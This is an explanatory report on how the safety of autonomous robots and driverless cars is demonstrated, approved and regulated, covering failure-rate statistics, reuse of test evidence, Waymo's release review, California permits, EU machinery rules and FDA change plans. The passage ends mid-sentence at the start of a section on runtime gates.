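Suppose a robot has run for 10,000 hours without a harmful failure, but a person was near it for only 2% of that time. The $3/n$ rule gives a 95% upper bound of one failure per 3,333 hours overall. Only 200 of those hours count as evidence that the robot is safe near people, so the bound for that setting is one failure per 67 hours.

If the robot harms someone during those 200 hours, the factor of three no longer applies. PTC's *Confidence Intervals*, from an engineering software company, gives the general rule, which takes the upper bound from a chi-square distribution with $2(r+1)$ degrees of freedom, where $r$ is the number of failures. Half of that distribution's 95th percentile replaces the three:

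| Hours counted | Failures | Factor | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0 | 3.00 | One per 3,333 hours |
| 200 near people | 0 | 3.00 | One per 67 hours |
| 200 near people | 1 | 4.74 | One per 42 hours |
| 200 near people | 2 | 6.30 | One per 32 hours |

The robot may be far safer than one failure per 67 hours, but 200 hours without a failure cannot rule out a rate that high. To support a bound of one failure per 3,333 hours near people, it would need 10,000 failure-free hours near them. If people are nearby 2% of the time, that requires 500,000 hours of operation, or 57 years for one robot running day and night. The hours that Digit logged behind barriers likewise add nothing to its hours near people.

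After one failure, the robot would need about 117 more hours near people without another failure to return to the earlier bound of one failure per 67 hours. If it spent 2% of its operating time near people, that would take about 5,800 hours of operation.

The figures also depend on what "near" means. If the site counts every hour with someone anywhere in the aisle, exposure might rise from 2% to 10% and the bound would improve fivefold, with no change in what the robot did. A better definition would count only time when a person was close enough to require the robot to slow down. The site should also keep a separate count for each human-presence class, since 200 hours near trained workers include no hours near children.

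Poor records weaken the evidence too. When it is unclear what kind of failure occurred, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) takes a cautious approach, calculating the confidence for every possible classification and using the lowest. Suppose the log contains two bumps that occurred while a pallet blocked the camera, so nobody knows whether the arm hit a worker or a trolley. The tester should then assume that both bumps hit workers and use the bound of one per 32 hours.

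A supplier can also make the same record look better by lowering the confidence level. At 50% confidence, 200 hours without a failure give a rate of one failure per 289 hours. PTC's *Zero Failure Calculations* warns against giving such a figure much weight, because "we are not really 50% confident of anything". It is only the failure rate at which a system would have a 50% chance of running 200 hours without a failure.

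### The 275-million-mile problem

The best-known use of this calculation is in a report from RAND, a research institute. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

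That was the best case. Estimating the same death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. The researchers concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate safety before release. Waymo's driverless cars have since driven close to the lower figure, but they did so while carrying passengers on public roads.

Counting events that happen more often reduces the number of miles needed. In a reply titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, Bishop (2016) proposed counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags would still prevent many crashes from becoming fatal, and a hundred cars could drive the required million or so miles in a year.

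In the warehouse, the tester could count near misses, in which a worker and the moving arm come closer than the separation distance. Two hundred hours without a near miss would support the claim that the rate is below one per 67 hours. If a hundred near misses occur for every contact, the contact rate would be below one per 6,700 hours. But the developer would have to take that ratio from earlier versions, and version 8's faster arm gives workers less time to dodge, so a larger share of near misses could end in contact.

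Take-overs by a safety driver are an even less reliable substitute. Zhao, Robu and colleagues warn that a fall in take-overs doesn't show that a car is getting safer. As the car's software improves, the driver may trust it more, pay less attention and miss a necessary take-over. The supervisor in aisle 4 could become less attentive for the same reason.

By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and more than 10 billion in simulation, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). But simulated miles are evidence about performance on the road only if the simulator reproduces whatever causes failures there.

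A robot model's high score in one simulator may not carry over to a new test. In *ROBOGATE*, Azuki Kim (2026) reports that NVIDIA's robot model GR00T N1.6, fine-tuned on a standard set of tasks, succeeded in 97.65% of attempts in one simulator but in none of 68 industrial scenarios in another. A scripted controller completed all 68, so the scenarios were possible. Kim attributes the gap to the change of simulator, but the objects, layouts and camera positions also changed, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from the simulator itself.

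Developers can also reconstruct real conflicts. Kalra and Paddock describe test teams that study each take-over to work out whether the car would have crashed without it. If a supervisor stops version 8 just before it reaches a worker, engineers can rebuild the scene in a simulator, let the arm continue, and repeat the test with every later version. However, they have to guess what the worker would have done next, and the rebuilt scenes include only conflicts that earlier versions encountered, while a new version can create different ones.

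The public can understand a safety target based on human performance, but the amount of evidence needed to meet it varies by place. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, calculated how many miles are needed to meet a fatal-crash target with 95% confidence. The number was "only in the millions" for fleets in California, the United States and China, but 1.9 billion for Sweden, where human drivers already have very few fatal crashes. RAND's figure of 275 million miles is also in the millions, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

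Human records are also incomplete. Kalra and Paddock list 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but suggest that the true figure may be about 382. A driverless car that logs every crash, however minor, can therefore look worse than human drivers who report only half of theirs. In warehouses, injury totals can also mislead, because a human picker may strain their own back while a robot can injure someone else. A robot could cause fewer injuries in total and still put bystanders at greater risk.

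### Giving credit for earlier engineering evidence

The RAND calculation gives no credit for anything learned before the road test. Zhao, Robu and colleagues include it through conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states one limited belief, such as 90% confidence that a car already meets its design goal. The method then considers every pattern of beliefs consistent with that statement and uses the least favourable. For a record without failures, the required distance is approximately

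$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the failure rate to rule out, $\varepsilon$ the stricter design goal, $\theta$ the prior confidence that the car meets that goal, and $c$ the confidence required after testing.

The 275 million miles fall to 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and rise to 476 million with only 10%. The prior confidence could come from thorough checks of a simple emergency-stop system that does not use machine learning.

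The result depends heavily on $\theta$. An assessor who starts with 95% confidence that the car meets the stricter goal needs no road testing to reach 95% confidence in the weaker claim. The method protects against unstated assumptions but not overconfident assessors, so the developer should have to justify $\theta$ in writing before the trial.

### Searching for where failure begins

Even if a developer cannot collect millions of hours of evidence, it can still find the conditions in which a robot starts to fail and keep the robot away from them. ROBOGATE looks for these conditions in simulation for robots that pick up and place objects. It varies eight factors: friction, mass, off-centre weight, size, error in the arm's joint positions, obstacles, shape and placement.

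In the first stage of the search, Azuki Kim spread 20,000 runs across the possible conditions, half on a Franka Panda arm with a two-finger gripper and half on a UR5e arm with suction. The UR5e runs varied only five conditions. Software then divided the range of each continuous condition into ten bins and selected those in which the Franka succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The second stage added 10,000 Franka runs in those bins. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation.

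Kim used the Franka results to build a risk model that predicts the chance of failure from the conditions. Given one successful run and one failed run, the model rated the failed one as riskier 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a model built from the first stage alone. Guessing would give 50%. A simpler model, using only friction and mass, gives the friction $\mu^*$ at which an object of mass $m$ kilograms has a 50% chance of success:

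$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419m}{3.691 - 1.400m}$$

A 0.1-kilogram object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43. For a 1-kilogram object, the equation gives 0.82, although the paper's text has 0.62.

The paper turns its results into operating limits for the Franka: friction above 0.49, mass below 0.94 kilograms and joint error below 0.01 radians. A site could meet them with rubber-coated grippers, light objects and careful calibration. Limits like these are useful because software or a technician can check them, but these ones have two problems.

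Separate limits on friction and mass don't account for their combined effect. A 0.9-kilogram object with a friction coefficient of 0.5 meets both limits, but the friction-and-mass model predicts success only 35% of the time. A runtime gate should therefore check friction and mass together.

Second, a 50% chance of success is far too low for release. ROBOGATE's own gate requires at least 92% successful grasps, no more than 3% drops and no collisions, and it also limits missed grasps and working time. With a 92% boundary, the friction-and-mass model would limit the Franka to objects below about 250 grams, even at the highest friction tested.

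The gate also needs more runs than its 68 industrial scenarios provide. If 68 independent runs produced no collisions, they would show with 95% confidence only that the collision probability is below 4.3%. Showing that the drop rate is below 3% with the same confidence would take at least 99 independent runs without a drop.

ROBOGATE would be weak evidence about whether version 8, which has a suction gripper, drops objects. The simulated UR5e never dropped an object because the simulator locks each object to the suction gripper on contact. Kim planned 500 runs with a real Franka to test whether the failure boundary holds outside the simulator.

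### Why a targeted search does not give a field rate

The Franka succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread runs and 63.9% of the targeted ones. Most of the original range was very difficult for it, so concentrating the runs on the boundary raised its success rate. Neither figure predicts how often it would succeed in a factory, because the experimenter chose how often each condition appeared.

To estimate the field rate, the tester has to weight the failure probability in each condition, $f_i$, by how often that condition occurs at the site, $w_i$:

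$$p_{\text{field}} = \sum_i w_i f_i$$

Suppose tests show that version 8 has trouble with torn boxes, so the tester tries it on 500 torn boxes and 500 intact ones. At the site, only one box in 500 is torn.

| Box | Share at the site | Drops in the test | Contribution to the site's drop rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 0.2% | 100 in 500 | About 0.04% |
| Sound | 99.8% | 0 in 500 | Up to 0.6% |

The robot dropped 10% of the boxes in the test, but the expected drop rate at the site is at most about 0.64%. Most of that figure comes from uncertainty about undamaged boxes, so banning torn ones would barely lower it. The targeted test can justify a ban on torn boxes, but the developer still needs many ordinary picks to show that the normal work is safe.

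A search that finds no failures has the same limitation, because the $3/n$ rule applies only to a fair sample of the site's work. A tester who looked only where failures seemed likely may have missed a common condition that nobody suspected.

### Reusing evidence from another setting

If the robot and the relevant conditions are the same, the tester can add the old and new records together, but must count the old failures as well as the old hours. NIST allows earlier failures and test hours to count when they come from the same system, or from one the assessor believes is equally reliable.

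In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) offer a method for reusing evidence when the new setting is similar but not identical to the old one. They argue that developers tend to reuse all of the earlier evidence or none of it, and that both are mistakes when the new setting is probably, but not certainly, no worse. Their method gives the earlier evidence partial credit, based on how confident the assessor is that the failure probability has not increased.

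In one example, an unchanged driverless car moves from autumn and winter to spring and summer in the same city. The share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The assessor needs to support the claim that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000 per scenario. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, confidence in that claim is 84.4% if the car has done no winter driving, and about 89.9% if it has also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure.

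The 1,000 winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. More winter driving adds less and less, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is no worse. The step from 14% and 9% to "90% confident" is also a judgement, and a different one would change the figure of 120.

Version 8's move from aisle 4 to the shop floor does not qualify for this credit, because children and distracted customers add dangers that the aisle record cannot cover. Its shop record is also not enough on its own to support use in the aisle, where the arm may move four times as fast and carry a heavier box. A second aisle with the same width, speed limit and training requirements, but fewer workers, would be a better candidate.

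### Reusing evidence from another version

Zhao, Salako and colleagues treat thorough retraining of a machine-learning component, like a move to another country, as a change that can alter the failure rate. A simple safety system that has not changed may justify carrying over some confidence from before the retraining, but even this is uncertain, because the new software may put the safety system in situations it did not face before.

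*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that update themselves, requires evidence for the complete combination of components under the intended conditions. The checks it recommends before reusing safety evidence would apply to version 8 roughly as follows:

| Change | What to check before reusing earlier evidence |
|---|---|
| Retrained movement planner | Harmful events in both the old and new conditions, including during the trials |
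| New setting | Whether earlier tests covered its conditions, and whether sensor data and commands still mean the same |
| New gripper, sensor or control link | Sensing errors, motor limits, timing and handovers between skills |
| New person detector or stop routine | Missed people, slow responses and whether the robot can still reach a safe state |

Evidence about a detector can stop being valid even if nobody changes the detector. Version 8's planner may move the arm in front of the camera more often, so the detector misses people it would have found with version 7. The developer can keep version 7's results for floor grip if the wheels, weight and driving speeds are the same, but has to repeat the person-detection tests.

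A failed test also remains relevant after a repair. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) questions the intuition that fixing the fault, restarting the test and ignoring the earlier failure is cautious. The repair might not work, or might introduce another fault. A robot whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. If the developer tests it ten times and the repairs in between change nothing, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once.

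The assessor should therefore see every earlier attempt. *Who Improves the Robot?* calls for fresh evidence, or a statistical correction, when developers have used test results to improve the system. The developer of version 8 could reserve some boxes and aisle layouts for the final test.

Even valid evidence for each version does not show that a long series of updates is safe. If $\delta_k$ is an upper bound on the probability of a harmful event during update period $k$, the survey gives this limit for all $K$ periods together:

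$$\Pr(\text{at least one harmful event}) \le \sum_{k=1}^{K} \delta_k$$

If a developer updates monthly with a bound of 1% for each month, the bound for the year is 12%. The developer also has to include any harm during failed trials and rollbacks, since a version that never gets approval can still injure a worker.

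## Approving a version and attaching conditions

Even when a version tests well, someone has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable and under what conditions. The developer of version 8 might have braking tests with no failures, a few hundred hours of operation near trained workers, and almost no direct evidence about serious injuries. No formula can decide from this evidence whether to release the version. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published one of the most detailed accounts of how a company makes this decision.

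*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out the criteria for approving a version and the people involved. Industry standards and regulations for driverless cars define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. All nine authors worked at Waymo, so the paper is the company's description of its own procedure.

### What Waymo approves

Waymo reviews each release for a *context*, which has four parts: the vehicle and its operational configuration, the operational design domain (ODD), the places where the cars will run, and the size of the deployment. The configuration is a version fitted to one vehicle model for one use, such as ride-hailing. The ODD and the places describe the setting.

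The approval should include the fleet size because a larger fleet has more events at the same rate, as with the injury targets for aisle 4. If a driverless car gets stranded once in 50,000 miles, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week would leave two cars a week stuck in the road, and a city could probably cope. At 5 million miles a week, a hundred cars would get stuck, and some of them would block an ambulance. Waymo therefore considers the planned scale when it sets targets for strandings.

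Reviewers apply twelve criteria to each candidate:

| Criterion | What reviewers examine | What they judge it against |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | Risk targets, and completion of every planned analysis |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do | Whether staff have assessed and dealt with serious weaknesses |
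| Verification and validation | Whether the system meets each written requirement | A measurable pass mark for each requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users start | A reference model of good driving, such as an unimpaired, attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity | Adjusted human rates and earlier releases |
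| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slowing and strandings | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Pass marks for groups of scenarios, and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the context |
| High-severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury | Minimum coverage and driving skill |
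| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, rated by their worst plausible result | Whether staff have dealt with every relevant bug |
| Risk management | Gaps between intended and expected behaviour | Review and timely resolution of anything above "very low" risk |
| Field safety | Problems that appear in operation | Prompt action, up to suspending the service |

Several of these criteria apply to the company's work as well as the car's driving. Under risk management, for example, reviewers check how many issues remain open and whether staff closed the others on time.

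The high-severity criterion includes how often testers still discover new kinds of dangerous scenario, which is a useful check for ones they have not yet thought of. If they find as many new kinds in the fiftieth week of testing as in the fifth, their list of scenarios is far from complete.

Vulnerable road users have their own criterion, so a better overall collision rate can't hide greater harm to them. Suppose a release cuts collisions with other vehicles from 10 to 7 per million miles, while collisions with pedestrians double from 0.5 to 1. The total falls from 10.5 to 8, although pedestrians are worse off. The developer of version 8 could make the same check by keeping separate counts for each human-presence class.

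Reviewers combine tests of the candidate with operating data from earlier releases, if those releases behave similarly enough for the data to be relevant. Separate reviews, outside the twelve criteria, cover whether operations staff and incident teams are ready for a new capability, such as freeway driving. Waymo may add another review when it changes the sensors or the vehicle model. New evaluation methods usually start as background information and may later become formal criteria.

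### Who decides, and when they set the targets

Three levels of staff take part, and each has one job before the review and another during it:

| Level | Before the review | During the review |
|---|---|---|
| Methodology owners, one for each method | Recommend targets | Report how the candidate did under their method |
| Steering committee of senior leaders | Turn the recommendations into guidance on targets | Weigh the reports together and draft a recommendation |
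| Safety Board | Approves or changes the targets | Decides on the release and its conditions |

Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation cycle. If a robot's target is one dropped box in 100 hours and version 8 drops one in 90, a manager with a delivery date may argue that the difference doesn't matter. That argument is harder to make if the manager signed the target a month earlier.

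A target set in advance can still be lenient, and a company could lower it before the next cycle. An assessor should therefore also ask for the targets from earlier cycles and the reason for each change.

A firm with twenty employees can't fill three committees, but it can give the three roles to different people. The engineer who ran the braking tests reports the results, a colleague from another team recommends a decision, and someone who isn't responsible for the delivery date makes the final decision.

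### Four controls on the release

Favarò and colleagues describe approval as more than a pass or fail, because the Safety Board also decides how the release will happen. It has four main controls:

| Control | At Waymo | For version 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions in scope | Denser fog can stay out until the company is confident in the car's performance | Dry floors only, so the robot keeps away from the loading door |
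| Phased rollout | The release reaches the fleet in steps in each city, under extra monitoring | One robot for two weeks, then the other four |
| Cap on total use | The fleet may drive only a set number of miles | 200 hours near people before the next review |
| Division between places | Some cities get fewer miles than others | Most of the hours in aisle 4, a few in a busier aisle |

Dividing the mileage is useful because one ODD can hide differences between cities. Two cities may both stay within the permitted range of rainfall, but one may spend far more of the year near the upper end. If $m_i$ is the distance driven in city $i$ and $r_i$ is the rate of harm there, the expected number of harmful events is

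$$H = \sum_i m_i r_i$$

Suppose the company expects one injury crash per 2 million miles in city A and one per million in city B. If it splits 4 million miles equally between them, it should expect three crashes. If it drives 3 million miles in A and 1 million in B, it should expect 2.5, and it will still learn something about B.

The same equation can also be used to set the cap. If the evidence supports a rate no higher than $r$, and the site will accept at most $H$ expected injuries before the next review, the cap is $H/r$. For example, suppose the evidence for version 8 supports a rate no higher than one first-aid injury per 2,000 hours near people, and the site accepts 0.1 expected injuries, or roughly a 10% chance of at least one. The cap is then 200 hours. Five robots that each spend ten hours a week near people would reach it in four weeks.

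A cap on the size of a release limits how many people a mistake can hurt and gives the developer time to find it. Like updating only one robot in a fleet, a cap does not lower the risk to each person nearby, so if the risk per hour near people is unacceptable, a small release is unacceptable too.

Phased rollout also tests the review. If the reviewers predicted one emergency stop per 100 hours and the first robot makes five in that time, their evidence was wrong, even if nobody got hurt. The developer should write down these predictions before the rollout starts, including ones about events too minor to count as failures.

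### Weak points in the procedure

Waymo's paper contains no numerical targets, so an outsider can see what the company measures but not how good a result has to be. Two companies could apply the same twelve criteria with very different strictness. Favarò and colleagues reply that industry and regulators need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first settle which measurements to use. They add that other Waymo papers explain how the company sets some of its targets. This is a fair reason not to propose a common standard yet, but it does not explain why a company could not publish the targets it already uses.

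No single criterion decides the outcome. Waymo does not formally rank the twelve criteria, and reviewers use judgement to combine them. The company argues that no one method covers every source of harm, and that nobody can yet express all the risks of such a complex system as one number. It also says that single events have blocked a deployment or restricted an active one.

When reviewers combine results by judgement, they can let strength in one area excuse weakness in another. In the upgrade checks that Qin and colleagues tested on a simulated arm, a high score on one check could not make up for failing another. A developer can use both approaches. Version 8 should have to meet a few fixed minimums, such as stopping within the separation distance, detecting a kneeling worker and returning safely to version 7. Reviewers can then weigh the rest, including how often it blocks the aisle or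 makes workers change their route.

The most serious objection is that the company running the review profits from approval. Waymo's main answer is its safety case, which a separate team writes. Certified safety experts lead that team, and they did not develop or carry out the methods they describe. The owners of those methods check the text for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. According to Favarò and colleagues, separate authorship makes it easier to find flaws in the argument and reduces confirmation bias.

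That arrangement probably catches honest mistakes, but everyone involved works for Waymo and shares its interest in expanding. In the safety case, Waymo argues that its criteria, methods and governance will produce safe releases if staff apply them consistently. The readiness review assesses whether a particular release is safe in a particular city, so even a sound safety case would not reveal that reviewers had rushed that decision.

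According to the paper, the twelve criteria are not sufficient, and they depend on resources, tools and safety management that it does not describe. A robot company that copied only the table of criteria would still need to supply these itself.

### UL 4600 and outside assessment

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, first published in 2020. It covers the content of a safety case in detail, with prompts about hazards that developers tend to forget, and calls for an assessor independent of the developers. Like Waymo's paper, it sets no numerical level of acceptable risk. The assessor may work for the same company as the developers, so a product can conform to the standard without being examined by an outsider.

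Other driverless-vehicle companies have been more open about parts of this process. Favarò and colleagues note that Aurora has published the structure of its safety case and that Gatik has committed to validation of its safety determination. Critics can check a published structure for missing arguments, but they would need the evidence to tell whether the arguments are true.

An outside assessor has less reason than the company to want the release, and can compare one company's standards with another's. But the company usually pays the assessor and chooses what to show, and its own engineers understand the system better. A warehouse owner who plans to use version 8 in aisle 4 should check that the outside report covers that version and that aisle, rather than version 7 or the fenced cell. The owner should also ask whether the assessor saw the failed tests or only a summary.

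### What the decision record should hold

Somebody may need to know why version 8 was allowed into aisle 4 at 0.5 m/s after the people who made the decision have left. *RoboLineage* (2026), an open-source system that tracks how robot software changes from one round of training to the next, keeps a record of such decisions in a *deployment ticket*. An AI agent reads the test results and recommends whether to deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data. The ticket includes the reasons and links to the evidence, so a team can tell a version held back for lack of tests from one that has become worse at something the previous version could do.

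The ticket is a good starting point, but an approval for one setting needs a few more fields. With invented entries, the record for version 8 might look like this:

| Field | Entry for version 8 | In *RoboLineage*'s ticket? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic hash of the model, with links to its training data and parent version | Yes |
| Recommendation and confidence | Deploy, moderate confidence | Yes |
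| Evidence and threshold checks | Braking tests, shadow-running log and 300 supervised hours, each with its target | Yes |
| Blocking risks | None open | Yes |
| Gaps in coverage | No tests with more than three workers in the aisle | Yes |
| Rollback target | Version 7 | Yes |
| Required approvals | Developer's safety lead and warehouse manager | Yes |
| Setting | Aisle 4, 22:00–06:00, dry floor, at most three trained workers | No separate field |
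| Release controls | One robot for two weeks, then five, at no more than 0.5 m/s | No separate field |
| End of permission | After 200 hours near people, or on 1 March | No separate field |
| Disagreement | Night supervisor asked for 0.3 m/s, with the reason for refusing | No separate field |

The hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. A technician can use it to confirm that the robot is running the approved version. *RoboLineage* also freezes the list of training data before training begins and makes each version's identifying record unchangeable afterwards.

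Recording a gap in test coverage does not prevent the untested situation from occurring. For example, a fourth worker may walk in even if the record says that nobody tested the robot with four workers. For each gap, the person who approves the release should either add a condition that keeps the robot out of the untested situation or explain why the risk is acceptable.

The ticket is only advisory. The system records the decision, but the laboratory's own approved tools switch versions, issue rollback commands and operate the safety interlocks, and an operator has to confirm a deployment or rollback. This separation is sensible because an error in the agent's reasoning cannot by itself put a version on a robot.

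*RoboLineage*'s experiments examined how well AI agents review recorded robot runs, how much labour they save and whether they can guide new data collection. They were not designed to measure whether the release recommendations were right. On 500 runs, the agents agreed with experts 96% of the time about whether the task had succeeded, close to the 97% agreement between human reviewers. That is useful for sorting training data, but the same process also judges the tests before a release. A tester can't use labels that are wrong 4% of the time to show that version 8 drops fewer than 1% of boxes. A gripper sensor or a person should confirm each test result.

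### California's three permits

Some releases also need a regulator's permission. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), some took effect at once and others would follow over several months. Companies have to progress from testing with a driver to driverless testing, and only then to commercial use. For an ordinary car that needs no driver, the permits compare as follows:

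| | Testing with a driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's seat | A test driver who can take over at any time | May be empty | May be empty |
| Testing required first | Controlled tests that imitate each ODD | 50,000 miles on public roads with a test driver | 50,000 miles of driverless testing on public roads |
| Paying passengers | No | No | Possible, with separate permission from the utilities commission |
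| Length of permit | Two years | Two years | No fixed end |
| Extra miles before changing a listed condition | None set | 25,000 with a test driver | 25,000 under either testing permit |

Heavy trucks need ten times the mileage, though companies can drive much of it in other states. Meeting the requirement is a condition of entry and proves little about safety. By the rule of three from the previous section, 50,000 miles without a crash would show only that the car crashes less often than about once every 16,700 miles.

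Approval therefore has to rest mainly on the safety case, which California now requires at every stage, even for testing with a driver. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lists 14 topics, including how the company integrates its system into the vehicle, responds to incidents and trains remote staff. The safety case must cover the ODD only when the vehicle operates without a driver. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts California's requirement with the federal government's voluntary self-assessments, which regulators neither approve nor comment on. Some companies objected that the requirement is broader than the definition of a safety case in UL 4600, but the DMV kept it.

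In California, the company submits a "comprehensive description" of its safety case and describes the evidence, so reviewers may never see the full case. They can ask for more information and bring in outside experts. Before granting a deployment permit, the department must be satisfied from the testing that the system poses no "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules do not define this term. California therefore requires an outside decision-maker, as well as the company, to make the kind of judgement Waymo describes. Like Waymo, it has not published a numerical target.

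California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists seven changes that require an amended permit:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher
- a new geographic area
- removal of a restricted condition, such as a ban on driving in heavy rain
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation

The company has to wait for approval before it deploys any of these seven changes. New software alone is not one of them, so the company can install a retrained driving model on every car in an approved area without an amended permit, if the update involves none of the seven. The company's own review is the main check on such updates before release.

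The speed rule also allows large increases. A car approved for 35 miles per hour could go up to 50 without an amendment if it stayed on approved types of road. Its kinetic energy and its braking distance on the same surface would both about double. For version 8, a rule that didn't cover such a large change would leave out most of what determines the separation distance.

California sometimes requires cars to be updated to a new version. Once a company has validated and released an update needed for safety, new traffic laws or revised maps, a privately owned car is not allowed to drive itself on public roads until it has the update. A version that was safe last year may not reflect this year's road layout.

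Applicants must also certify that their vehicles cannot operate in autonomous mode outside the stated ODD, so the permit depends on a working runtime gate. The department can narrow a permit later. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that on 11 November 2026 the department barred Waymo from freeways under both its deployment and driverless-testing permits. The rules may also change. In May, Covington reported that the Teamsters union had vowed to sue and that state and federal politicians had promised to overturn the rules.

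### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which covers warehouse and factory robots, applies from 20 January 2027. Machines already on the market under the older directive can stay in use. But ABB, a robot maker, says that an old machine counts as new if somebody makes a "substantial modification" to it after that date. It then needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law.

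An update that the manufacturer planned does not count as a substantial modification, but the same change might if someone else makes it. Suppose the warehouse retrains version 8 on its own boxes and the arm then swings wider, so the aisle needs a new guard. If the developer had not foreseen this, the warehouse would take on a manufacturer's legal duties for the modified robot. The site operator should therefore get written confirmation of which local changes the developer has planned for, before anyone makes them.

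The Regulation places safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning in its strictest category. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* says that this category also covers machines with such safety systems built in. *EU Machinery Regulation*, by the testing and certification company Nemko, says that manufacturers cannot certify these products themselves and must use a notified body, an outside organisation authorised by a government to assess products.

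It is unclear exactly what that category covers. Nemko says it covers any AI system that performs a safety function, while the legal wording refers to behaviour that evolves. A person detector that learned from a million images and then stayed fixed might fit the first description but not the second. If a separate, conventional controller handled every safety stop, version 8's movement planner would have no safety function and would be easier to classify.

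The Regulation's rules for machines whose behaviour evolves tie permission to a setting more directly than its rules on modification do. The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must record data about safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Manufacturers must also make it possible to trace which versions of the safety software were installed over the previous five years. A warehouse could use that record to check whether it had approved the version running when an accident happened.

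The rules for AI in machinery changed again on 27 July 2026, when an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk body EUROGIP, reports that the law moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission still has to write those requirements, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German organisation for workplace safety standards.

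A manufacturer preparing for January 2027 knows most of the general rules but not the detailed ones for AI. In May, before the law was formally adopted, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) described a transitional arrangement that would let manufacturers rely on standards written for the AI Act until standards specific to machinery exist. Until any such standards are published, manufacturers would have to assess risks against current technical standards and scientific knowledge. A developer that releases version 8 in this period should record which standards it used and when, since a later assessor may apply different ones.

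### Pre-authorised changes to medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future versions of a medical device in advance. Since December 2022, US law has allowed a manufacturer to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its application for a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again for each one.

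The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI-enabled device software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

- *Description of modifications*: the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- *Modification protocol*: how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and install the update.
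- *Impact assessment*: the benefits and risks of the changes, alone and in combination, and how the protocol controls those risks.

The changes in a plan have to keep the device within its intended use. A plan might let a company retrain disease-detection software on images from a new scanner model, but it normally could not extend a device for adults to children. Some plans can allow different versions at different hospitals, each adapted to local patients or equipment. This comes close to releasing versions by setting, although the manufacturer has to test and track every local version.

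The FDA's method requires a regulator to examine the intended changes and the tests, unlike the European Union's exemption for planned machine updates. A manufacturer that departs from the plan may need a new application, so a vague promise to improve the model gives it little freedom to make changes without one.

The warehouse could apply the same idea to version 8 by contract. It might agree in advance to let the developer retrain the planner on new box designs, provided that the arm's reach, top speed and stopping time do not increase and the robot passes tests on boxes reserved for testing. A new gripper or a move to the shop floor would need a separate decision.

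Because the tests in such a plan are older than the versions being tested, a retrained planner could pass all of them and still regularly behave in a way nobody anticipated, such as pausing with a box above the walkway. Small losses can also add up if the developer compares each version only with the one before. The agreement should require every new version to match version 8's original results as well, and should expire after a fixed number of updates so that people have to review the tests.

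## Keeping a running system inside its permitted settings

The approval for version 8 covers aisle 4 at night, on a dry floor, at no more than 0.5 m/s and with at most three trained workers present. During a shift a lamp can fail, a pipe can leak or a fourth worker can walk in. The runtime gate has to detect such changes and respond before the robot acts outside its approval.

### The steps of a runtime gate

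The gate repeats four steps, many times a second for an approaching person and less often for slow changes such as a damp floor:

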